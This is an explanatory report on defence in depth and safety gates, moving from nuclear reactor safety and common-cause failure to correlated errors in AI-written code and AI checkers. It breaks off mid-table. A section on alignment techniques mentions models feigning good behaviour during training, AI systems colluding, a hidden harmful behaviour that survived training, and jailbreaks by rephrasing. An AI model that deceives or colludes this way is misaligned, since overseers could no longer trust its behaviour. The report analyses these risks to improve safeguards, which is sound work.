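# Defence-in-depth checklists and how safety gates let protective layers be skipped

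## Safety gates, protective layers and defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several protective layers against a hazard, so that no single failure leads to harm. A protective layer is a measure that can by itself prevent or limit a given harm when other measures have failed. Nuclear engineers have used the idea since the 1950s, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use it in their safety policies.

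Somebody usually has to decide whether the protective layers are in place before a system goes into service. This is a safety gate, a formal decision, based on set questions, to allow or stop the release, change or continued use of a system. Gates can fail in many ways, including the one discussed here, where a system is approved although nobody checked one of the layers it was supposed to have.

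A school trip to a lake illustrates these terms. The life jackets are a protective layer, since they keep a child afloat who falls out of a canoe and cannot swim. The head teacher's decision to sign the trip form is a safety gate, which depends on the answers in the form. A checklist is a list of items that each need an answer in every case, so the form is a checklist if it lists life jackets, a rescue boat and a first-aider and the head must tick every line before signing. In a flowchart, each answer determines what comes next. The form would be a flowchart if it opened with "Is the water less than a metre deep?" and an arrow ran from "yes" straight to "approved".

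Now suppose the lake is shallow at the jetty and deep twenty metres out. The teacher answers "yes", the trip goes ahead, and nobody has looked at the life jackets. This is a bypass failure: a case gets approval although nobody examined a required layer. The jackets may be in perfect order. The fault lies in the approval, which would have been the same had they been rotten. (A pupil who wriggles out of a sound jacket on the water has defeated a working layer, which is a different matter.)

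### From lines of defence to five levels

Defence in depth began as a military idea. An army with several lines of defence, rather than one strong one, can delay an attacker even after the front line falls. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) find the first nuclear use of the idea in a letter to Congress of March 1956. In it, the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission set out three steps: recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents acceptably improbable, and protect the public by containment and isolation if one happens. A 1957 government study described two lines of defence, the reactor vessel and the shell around it. By 1967 the lines included more than physical barriers: first came quality in design,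 construction and operation, then systems that prevent accidents, then systems that limit the consequences.

The definition of defence in depth has never been fully settled. The NRC refers to successive compensatory measures in its strategic plan and to multiple independent and redundant layers in its public glossary. Drouin and colleagues point out that such wording leaves unclear whether one system with several duplicate sets of equipment counts as one layer or several. This matters for checklists, because if duplicates count as separate layers, two identical pumps meet a requirement for two layers.

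The five-level scheme that the nuclear industry still uses received its fullest early treatment from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group's tenth report, the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), goes by the short name INSAG-10. It distinguishes barriers from levels. A barrier is a physical thing that confines radioactive material, and a water-cooled reactor at power typically has four:

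- the fuel matrix, which is the solid fuel material itself
- the cladding, a sealed metal casing around the fuel
- the boundary of the reactor coolant system, the heavy steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water
- the containment, a sealable building around the rest

Barriers alone do not give enough assurance, because the concept of a barrier does not include any means of protecting it. The group therefore adds five levels of equipment and procedures. If one level fails, the next takes effect.

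| Level | Aim | Main means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation | Wide safety margins, proven materials, trained operators |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance | Automatic limits on reactor power and coolant pressure |
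| 3 | Control accidents that the design allows for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures | Safety systems that respond to a broken coolant pipe |
| 4 | Control severe conditions, stop the accident from progressing and limit its consequences | Complementary measures; accident management | Filtered venting of the containment; emergency use of any fresh water source |
| 5 | Reduce the radiological consequences of a significant release | Off-site emergency response | Sheltering, evacuation, control of foodstuffs |

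The first four levels protect the barriers and limit releases, while Level 5 protects people after a significant release. The group gives priority to prevention because a plant behaves less predictably the further it moves from normal conditions. But it also holds that it would be inconsistent to drop off-site emergency plans just because the earlier levels should be enough. The scheme also depends on the levels being independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't cause another to fail or make that more likely.

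The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), revised to include lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi accident, retains the five levels but acknowledges two interpretations of where Level 3 ends. Equipment for accidents worse than the original design basis belongs to Level 3 in one interpretation, as long as the aim is still to keep the core from melting, and to Level 4 in the other. The same pump can therefore be on different levels in two analyses. It is safer for a reviewer to ask about the pump itself than to ask only whether "Level 4 is in place", because a truthful yes may mean different things in each analysis.

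### What Three Mile Island and Chernobyl added

The early scheme had three levels, roughly the first three in the table. In 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted severely. An NRC task force, which Drouin and colleagues quote, concluded that any level of prevention has a limit, because systems and operators interact in ways that nobody anticipates. The accident also drew attention to the operators and their instruments and controls.

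Studies of severe accidents found that in most cases a substantial time passes between the first event and the point when it is too late to prevent core damage, and a prepared crew can use that time. According to the IAEA report of 1996, plants responded with accident management and with measures against the loss of whole redundant systems, such as the entire electrical supply. They also wrote emergency procedures based on symptoms operators can see, and arranged for emergency response on and off the site. Levels 4 and 5 of defence in depth come largely from this work.

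The 1986 Chernobyl accident widened defence in depth again to include institutional safeguards, namely an effective regulator, a safety culture and plans for long-lasting contamination. The foreword to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) adds that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including the need for better operator training and systematic study of operating experience.

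All this made defence in depth harder to verify. An inspector can measure the thickness of a pipe, but INSAG-10 acknowledges that probabilistic methods, which estimate how likely accidents are, have difficulty with organisation, safety culture and some kinds of human error.

### Two rules about missing and defective layers

Much of the argument about safety gates depends on two rules in INSAG-10. The first, in paragraph 23, is that having several elements of defence in depth does not justify continued operation when one of them is absent. All the elements are normally available while a plant is at power, and an appropriate number are available at other times.

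Under the rule, losing one of five layers is not acceptable just because four remain. Elsewhere in the report, the IAEA group gives what amounts to a reason. When a plant has several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe enough failures to check whether it has it. With fewer levels, each remaining one must be much more reliable, and past experience can hardly confirm that it is. So losing a layer removes some protection and also makes claims about the other layers harder to support.

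The group allows some repairs without shutting the plant. Staff may take a safety system out of service for maintenance if they have evaluated the risk, checked that the state of the plant permits the work, and found ways to limit the possible consequences. For a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, independent levels may not be feasible, and designers then add precautions in materials, inspection and safety margins. The rule requires somebody to consider the gap in protection itself, rather than carry on because many layers remain.

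Paragraph 43 contains the other rule: "Accident management may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels." Measures against severe accidents generally face less stringent rules than the main safety systems do, and analysts may use best estimates for them instead of pessimistic assumptions. The group accepts this leniency because it expects severe accidents to be very rare, but a known defect at Level 1 or Level 3 makes them less rare and so removes the justification.

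The two rules imply that, at a safety gate, a good answer about one layer cannot replace an answer about another. If a strong containment is enough to end a review before anyone asks about the cooling system, the gate permits what both rules forbid, even if nobody decided to break them.

### How the idea reached AI

AI developers began using defence in depth much later. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a briefing for policymakers, reports that developers are adopting it to limit the effect of individual safeguard failures. They combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring.

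The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes defence in depth as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures across the stages of development and deployment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It compares this approach to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together reduce the risk substantially.

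A technical stack might consist of a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on user inputs and model outputs, and a monitor for dangerous content. Organisational measures include clear responsibility for each risk and a system for reporting incidents. Societal measures, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack, can be wholly outside the developer's reach.

These layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. Bengio and colleagues expect them to do less about what they call systemic risks, which arise from widespread use of AI across society and the economy and include effects on labour markets and human autonomy. This seems right, because a fall in employment is not caused by any particular answer that a filter could stop. A list of layers is therefore incomplete unless it names the harm they are meant to prevent, since a filter that protects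 against one harm may be irrelevant to another.

The evidence that AI's protective layers work is weaker than the vaccine comparison might suggest. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps, and one project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Success rates for one common kind of attack fell between 2024 and 2025 but remained relatively high. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards and work where the developer cannot monitor them, and the developer cannot recall the model. Developers also differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone examined a given layer.

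The structures also differ, because the nuclear levels form a sequence in which evacuation begins only when much else has failed, whereas a model's trained refusals and the filters around it all act on the same request at roughly the same time. Bengio and colleagues review evidence and make no policy recommendations, so they offer no counterpart to the two INSAG-10 rules. Whether a model may be released with a layer missing is left to developers' own policies and to legislators.

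### Absent, failed and unchecked layers

A protective layer may be missing, it may fail when needed, or nobody may have checked it. After an accident, people tend to treat these faults as the same, though they need different remedies.

At Chernobyl, a protective layer was absent because of a planned test, not a fault. Staff planned to test whether a turbine generator, as it ran down, could power the main circulating pumps after a loss of electricity. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the procedure called for them to isolate the emergency coolant injection system.

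The same reactor had emergency shutdown rods, but they failed when needed. According to the IAEA's 1992 account, a graphite section hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, with water beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, it displaced that water and briefly increased reactivity in the lower part of the core instead of reducing it. Full insertion took 18 seconds because the water in the narrow channel slowed the rod. The advisory group counts these rods among the design features that had a primary influence on the course of the accident.

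When a layer goes unchecked, the fault is in the safety gate. The layer itself may be sound, useless or absent, and the people who gave approval do not know which. An inventory of equipment will reveal an absent layer, and a realistic test may reveal one that fails, but finding an unchecked layer requires reading the gate's questions and the record of who answered them.

The word "bypass" can be misleading here. After Chernobyl, the NRC reviewed the controls at American plants, and its *Administrative Controls and Operational Practices* lists both the approval of tests and the "bypassing of safety systems" among its topics. Bypassing a safety system means disabling it, but a bypass failure happens in the approval and can occur while all the equipment is running.

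Defence in depth can also hide the problem. When one layer makes up for another's weakness, no harm follows, so an approval given without asking every question looks as good as a complete one. The IAEA group warns in INSAG-10 that having several layers does not excuse anyone from tracing incidents to their root causes, and it asks analysts to look especially for events that point to hidden deficiencies.

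The same report describes a large instance of unchecked protection, which resulted from a gap in the industry's analysis rather than in one gate's questions. Analysts had concentrated on accidents at full power. They searched less methodically for events that could start an accident at low power or during shutdown, and did not adequately investigate some operating conditions. Yet maintenance during shutdown can disable safety systems, and confinement requirements may be looser then. When probabilistic studies finally included shutdown, they estimated that its contribution to the frequency of core damage was of the same order of magnitude as that of normal operation. One danger they revealed was that water without boron, a neutron absorber, could enter the core of a pressurised water reactor, and plants then introduced further measures to prevent this.

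## When protective layers are independent

A reviewer can examine every protective layer on a list and still overestimate the protection, because layers that work well on their own may all fail together. Two layers are independent if layer B is as likely to fail when layer A has failed as when A has worked.

The most obvious way for layers to lose independence is common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several of them at once. On the school trip, one storm could swamp the rescue boat and block the road the first-aider needs, even if the head teacher had checked both that morning and found nothing wrong.

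### Redundancy, diversity and physical separation

Redundancy means having more items than the job needs, often identical copies. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If one fails to start, that suggests conditions are hard on pumps of this type, perhaps because of how staff maintain them, so the other pump should be judged more likely to fail too. A naive calculation would leave its chance of failure unchanged.

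Diversity means using different designs or working principles for the same job. An aircraft may carry instruments that measure altitude in physically different ways, so that whatever disrupts one is less likely to disrupt another. Yet Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that different sensors do not guarantee independence from design faults in the software that processes their readings.

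Physical separation puts distance or walls between layers. If two pumps are in separate buildings, a fire in one building will not disable both, but a bad batch of lubricant still can.

All these measures can make layers more independent, but none guarantees it. A drawing shows that two pumps have different makers and stand in different rooms, but not how often they will fail together.

### What the chemical industry asks of a layer

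Chemical engineers made independence a condition for counting a safeguard. Their method, layers of protection analysis (LOPA), dates from the 1990s and deals with one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a loss of cooling that bursts a vessel. In the central step, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), analysts combine the frequency of the initiating event with each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer fails when needed. They then determine whether the plant needs another layer.

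Suppose a vessel's cooling fails once in ten years, and the probability of failure on demand is 0.1 for the automatic shutdown and 0.01 for the relief valve. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one burst in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails at most one time in ten.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so LOPA counts a layer only if it works regardless of what started the accident and what has happened to the other layers. If a tank overflows because its level sensor has stuck, an alarm that reads the same sensor gets no credit, however good the alarm is.

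AIChE lists seven core attributes for an independent protective layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, functionality means that the layer works in actual service conditions and every operating mode where the hazardous event can occur. A nuclear analyst applying that test would have had to look at shutdown as well as full power, which the industry was slow to do. Access security and management of change matter because somebody may later switch off or alter a layer that was sound when the analyst counted it.

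### Three layers that each fail one time in ten

Take three layers, each with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, and assume that any one of them is enough to prevent the harm. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

which is once in 1,000 demands.

Now suppose the three layers share a component, such as a power supply, that fails on 1% of demands and disables all of them. Each layer still fails on 10% of demands, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. The shared component now accounts for one percentage point of that 10%, and the layer's own faults account for the other nine.

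The shared cause is absent on 99% of demands. On those, each layer must fail with probability 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or one in eleven, to keep its total at 10%. The chance that all three fail is therefore

0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ = 0.01 + 0.00074 = 0.01074,

or about once in 93 demands. A shared cause behind a tenth of each layer's failures makes joint failure nearly eleven times as frequent. Almost all of the result comes from the first term. The three layers' separate faults coincide less than once in 1,000 demands, and the power supply accounts for the rest.

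Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It is the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause makes the others fail too, and in this example it is 0.1. Littlewood cites work on hardware systems where the available data gave beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4, so the example is towards the low end. With a beta factor of 0.4, the same calculation gives a joint failure about once in 25 demands.

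Multiplying the probabilities anyway has a practical appeal, because testing a very reliable system directly takes so long. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in a million, it requires about 4.6 million. Testing two systems to one in 1,000 each and multiplying takes far fewer tests, but it relies on an assumption of independence in place of several million tests.

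### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of that assumption comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

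Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All the students received the same specification, which the researchers had cleaned up after an earlier experiment, and instructions not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the study, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Each program was tested on a different set, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

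Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed, or if it crashed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 cases, less than 1% of the total. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from the published failure rates if the failures had been independent.

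| Programs that failed on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The stronger evidence is on the right-hand side of the table, where three or more programs failed together in 704 of the million cases. Independent programs with the same failure rates would be expected to do so less than once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives a different result at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities, so a shared teacher does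 not explain them. The participant with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as the others.

The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the people who wrote them had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

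### Why separate work produces the same failures

The students shared a problem with some hard parts, rather than a physical component such as a power supply. Eckhardt and Lee had modeled this idea mathematically in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs written by different methods.

The model begins with the difficulty of a demand, written θ(x). This is the probability that a program fails on demand x, if someone picks the program at random from all those that a given way of working might produce. Suppose two teams work with no contact at all. On any particular demand x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x), exactly as independence requires. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the useful figure is the average over all demands:

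P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is what simple multiplication gives. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands, and it cannot be negative. Two programs can therefore fail independently only if every demand is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

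The effect is large even for the three layers that each fail 10% of the time. Suppose nine demands in ten are easy, and each layer fails on 5% of those, while the tenth is hard and each layer fails on 55%. The average is still 10%. The chance that all three fail is

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 0.0168,

or about once in 60 demands. That is worse than the shared power supply, and here the layers have no part in common. An engineer who searched the plant for shared components would find none.

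Littlewood and Miller let the two programs come from different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

Covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is smaller when the methods have different weak spots, and negative when A is strong where B is weak. A pair with negative covariance fails together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify claiming negative covariance for a real system. They report that the correlation was positive in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and negative in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors.

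So the best partner for a layer may not be the most reliable one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre but very different methods can make a better pair than two excellent ones that struggle with the same cases. But a different method can also make a worse partner if it is so poor that it fails nearly everywhere. To know which applies, a designer would need to estimate how difficult each demand is, which hardly anyone can do in practice. The model therefore helps explain why independence is unlikely, but how often a particular system's layers fail together has to be measured.

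### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have begun to take such measurements for AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 language models with five coding tools and asked each combination to write the missile program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening and went on to a million random cases.

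Of the 48 programs, 27 made no errors. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, against the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different suppliers gave little protection. Among pairs of failing programs from different coding tools, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the programming language did not remove the pattern either.

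Most of the failures came from two of the program's fifteen conditions. These test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of the AI systems calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The students made much the same kind of geometrical mistake, which fits the idea that parts of the problem itself are hard. Ron and colleagues also trace some failures to an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for theirs. Every version of a program is written from the same specification, so diversity among the programmers can do little about an error in it.

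Protection often depends on one model checking another's work, which helps only to the extent that the checker catches the errors the first model makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to this case. The chance that a flaw escapes is the rate at which the builder produces flaws times the rate at which the checker misses them, plus a covariance term that grows if both have trouble with the same material. Independence is therefore a property of the pair, so the same checker may be independent of one builder and closely correlated with another.

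Ghanem argues that this undermines a common substitute for measurement. An established engineering standard treats a reviewing organisation as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same language model. A human reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view is also no longer an independent check on it.

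The evidence on how strongly models' errors coincide is still patchy. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Ghanem, measured how much more often than chance models agree on wrong answers, and found that errors are becoming more correlated as models become more capable. If that continues, a developer who replaces two weak checkers with two strong ones will have fewer errors, but a larger share of them will get past both. Ghanem makes the broader claim that models with a common origin fail together when they write software, defend it and test it, but nobody has tested this across all three roles. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied automatic checks on the actions of AI agents and found that two language-model judges tend to miss the same cases, while a judge and a set of fixed rules miss cases almost independently.

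### Do alignment techniques share their failure conditions?

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether several of these techniques together amount to defence in depth.

They start from the premise, which few people in the field would dispute, that no single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. As evidence, they cite successful attacks on models whose developers put great effort into safety, and an experiment in which standard training failed to remove a hidden harmful behaviour.

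The next premise, that the value of a stack depends on how correlated its failures are, is right as a matter of arithmetic. Ten independent techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail whenever one does, the probability is still 0.1 and nine of the ten add nothing.

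The disputable premise is that real techniques do share many failure conditions. Dung and Mai examine seven:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they rate highly
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model does the rating, guided by written principles
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
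- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, in which developers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a task among weaker AI systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one

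They compare these with seven general conditions under which a technique might fail. This is how their summary assigns them:

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
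| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, spreads to other areas | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

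RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation appear together in five of the seven rows. They are also the cheapest to add to current models, because all three fit the usual training process. Developers are least likely to pay for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, the techniques that avoid most of these conditions.

Dung and Mai conclude that a developer who relies on the three cheap techniques faces more risk than one would expect with three layers of protection. They want researchers to favour techniques that fail under unusual conditions, often even over more reliable ones that fail along with the rest. Littlewood and Miller's formula supports the same choice. Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that threatens both. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two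 are compatible. Dung and Mai add that companies should develop and deploy dangerous systems more cautiously if most available techniques turn out to be highly correlated.

The table rests on the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and some entries could easily change. Their text is less favourable than the summary in places. It raises deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, while the summary lists iterated amplification as free of both.

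Techniques can share a failure condition without failing together. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, which could mean 5% or 95%. In the example with easy and hard demands, the hard demands put all three layers at risk, yet all three failed on only about 17% of them. The table therefore shows where correlation could come from but not how strong it is. It also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so a developer's full set of layers may be more varied than these seven techniques.

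### What partly dependent layers are still worth

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and critics of the shared-failure argument can reply that partly dependent layers still add protection. Software experiments support this reply. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

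Ron and colleagues found a smaller gain with AI-written programs, from an average of 387 failures per million cases to 131. More than half of the 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 times. Voting easily corrects for an outlier like that, but it did little about the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and trios failed 419 times.

A majority vote needs two correct programs, while a stack of protective layers needs only one layer to work, so the arithmetic of the three layers is a fairer test of the objection. This is how often all the layers fail when each fails 10% of the time:

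| Number of layers | Independent | One percentage point from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

The objection holds up well. Three partly dependent layers are more than nine times as good as one. In 10,000 demands, the third layer stops about 74 accidents that would have got past the first two, almost as many as the 90 it would stop if all the layers were independent. A reviewer who drops a layer because "they all share a power supply anyway" is making a serious mistake.

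But a safety gate usually has to judge the remaining risk, and the objection doesn't help with that. The three layers let through about 107 accidents in 10,000 demands, whereas multiplying their failure rates predicts 10. A gate that accepts one failure in 1,000 demands would approve this system based on the multiplied figure, even though the actual failure rate is nearly eleven times higher. Adding more layers of the same kind would not fix this, because the shared cause alone would still produce a failure once in 100 demands.

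Making each layer more reliable would not help much either. If engineers halve each layer's failure rate to 5% but leave the power supply alone, all three layers still fail together about once in 99 demands. If they halve the power supply's failure rate instead, joint failures fall to about one in 170. To find that improvement, a reviewer has to ask what could disable two layers at once, and a checklist that covers the layers one at a time does not include that question.

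## How a list of layers is built and verified before release

Reviewers can check whether two layers would fail together only if both are on the list. If the list is incomplete, a reviewer can tick every line honestly and still approve a system with an unguarded route to harm. A complete list can also mislead, because one tick may be based on a full test and another on a sentence in a design document, and both look the same on the form.

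### From a level of defence to a provision

An objective tree is a diagram that begins with a safety aim and branches downwards until it reaches things that a plant can install, write down or teach. The IAEA published this method in 2005, revised it in 2024, and calls it the only practical method now known for screening a plant's whole defence in depth. It has five steps:

1. Choose a level of defence, and state its objective and the barriers it protects. Level 2, for example, controls abnormal operation and keeps the fuel, its cladding and the coolant boundary intact.
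2. List the safety functions that the level depends on. The three fundamental ones are to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and confine radioactive material. The IAEA derives 21 narrower functions from them.
3. For each function, list the challenges, which are the general conditions that could stop the plant from performing it.
4. For each challenge, list the mechanisms, which are the specific events or processes that could bring it about.
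5. For each mechanism, list the provisions that could prevent it. A provision may be equipment, a safety margin, a natural property of the reactor, a procedure, a training course or an aspect of safety culture.

On the school trip, one function is to keep every child breathing, and deep water is a challenge to it. Two mechanisms are a canoe tipping over and a child slipping off the jetty before anyone has handed out the life jackets. A teacher who starts from the ways a child could end up in deep water will notice that the jetty has no railing, while one who starts from the equipment in the boathouse will list only the life jackets.

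The IAEA builds its trees from the top down for the same reason. It has drawn 62 trees, organised around 53 safety principles that range from the choice of site to emergency plans. Their content came from international standards and expert judgement, and a plant can add mechanisms and provisions required by its national rules or reactor type.

### One branch in full

The IAEA illustrates the method with a pressurised water reactor. The function is to prevent unacceptable reactivity transients (sudden changes in the chain reaction), and it matters at Levels 1 to 3. The challenge to this function is an insertion of positive reactivity, which makes the chain reaction grow.

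Seven mechanisms could cause this. A control rod could shoot out of the core, withdraw when it should not, or drop or sit out of line. Operators could start a coolant loop wrongly or make a refuelling mistake. Deposits that absorb neutrons could come loose from the core. Water could dilute the boron in the coolant, the danger analysts found when they finally studied shutdown.

Control rods absorb neutrons, so power rises when one withdraws by mistake. The IAEA lists eight provisions against this mechanism:

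| Provision | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Design margins that reduce the need for automatic control | Rods move less often, so there are fewer chances of a false movement |
| Operation with most rods already out of the core | Few rods are left to withdraw |
| Monitoring of rod position | Operators can see that a rod has moved |
| Limited speed of withdrawal | Power rises more slowly, which leaves time to respond |
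| Limited worth of each group of rods | One group can add only a limited amount of reactivity |
| Negative reactivity feedback | The reaction slows by itself as the core heats up |
| A reliable and fast shutdown system | It stops the chain reaction |
| Early detection of added reactivity | It provides the signal for a response |

To check a plant, reviewers work through the branch from the bottom up. They compare the eight provisions with what the plant has and judge how fully each is in place. They ask whether any provision needs another alongside it and whether any missing provision leaves a weakness. They then decide whether the plant prevents the mechanism, and finally whether it has dealt with the challenge.

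If a plant begins to vary its output with electricity demand, it runs with more rods partly inserted. This removes one provision, since there are now many rods to withdraw, and weakens another, since the rods move more often. The limits on rod speed and worth remain, as does the shutdown system. The plant may still be safe, because the IAEA accepts that some provisions are interchangeable. But the IAEA requires a detailed justification for any provision a plant leaves out, so the reviewers would have to explain why the remaining six are enough.

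A form with eight provisions ticked against rod withdrawal may describe only two or three protective layers, because some provisions cannot stop the accident alone. Early detection achieves nothing unless something responds to it, and an automatic shutdown system needs a signal, so the two together form one layer. A limit on withdrawal speed gives other measures more time but does not end the accident. The IAEA makes the same distinction between provisions that can stop a mechanism alone and those that need support.

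### What an inventory leaves out

The IAEA's method lists provisions but does not measure how effective they are, rank them or set a strict criterion for how much is enough. It also does not account for how extra equipment can complicate operation and create new ways to fail. Users choose the level of detail, so two competent teams could apply the same tree to the same plant and reach different conclusions.

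The IAEA suggests that a plant can demonstrate progress by showing, perhaps on a graph, that the number of provisions it has implemented is rising. This count needs particular care because the method doesn't weight provisions, so a new training course raises the count by as much as a new shutdown system.

A tree also contains only the mechanisms that somebody thought of. According to the IAEA, Level 1 may fail to prevent an abnormal event because the provisions didn't work or because nobody had considered the mechanism. Overlooked mechanisms are revealed by accidents and operating experience, not by ticking off a list. In the 2024 revision, the IAEA changed the levels assigned to 15 of the 53 safety principles in a 1999 scheme, so even an experienced industry's list needs regular correction.

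The trees are more helpful for checking whether the levels are independent. Only nine of the 53 principles belong to a single level, and 26 apply to all of Levels 1 to 4. One of the 26 is the quality of manufacture and construction. Poor quality makes equipment at all four levels less reliable at once, even if the levels share no pump or cable. The IAEA concludes that full independence is impossible because the levels face the same external hazards, share some equipment and depend on people. It asks for robust independence between systems whose joint failure would cause harm. Reviewers can use the principles that apply to more than one level to look for common causes of failure.

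### The American test of adequacy

An inventory lists a plant's protections, but reviewers at a safety gate must also decide whether those protections are enough. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry group, addressed that question in NEI 18-04 (2019), its guidance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The NRC endorsed the guidance in 2020.

NEI 18-04 sorts possible sequences of events by how often analysts expect them at one plant:

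| Type of event | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Once in 100 years or more often |
| Design basis event | Between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years |
| Beyond design basis event | Between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years |

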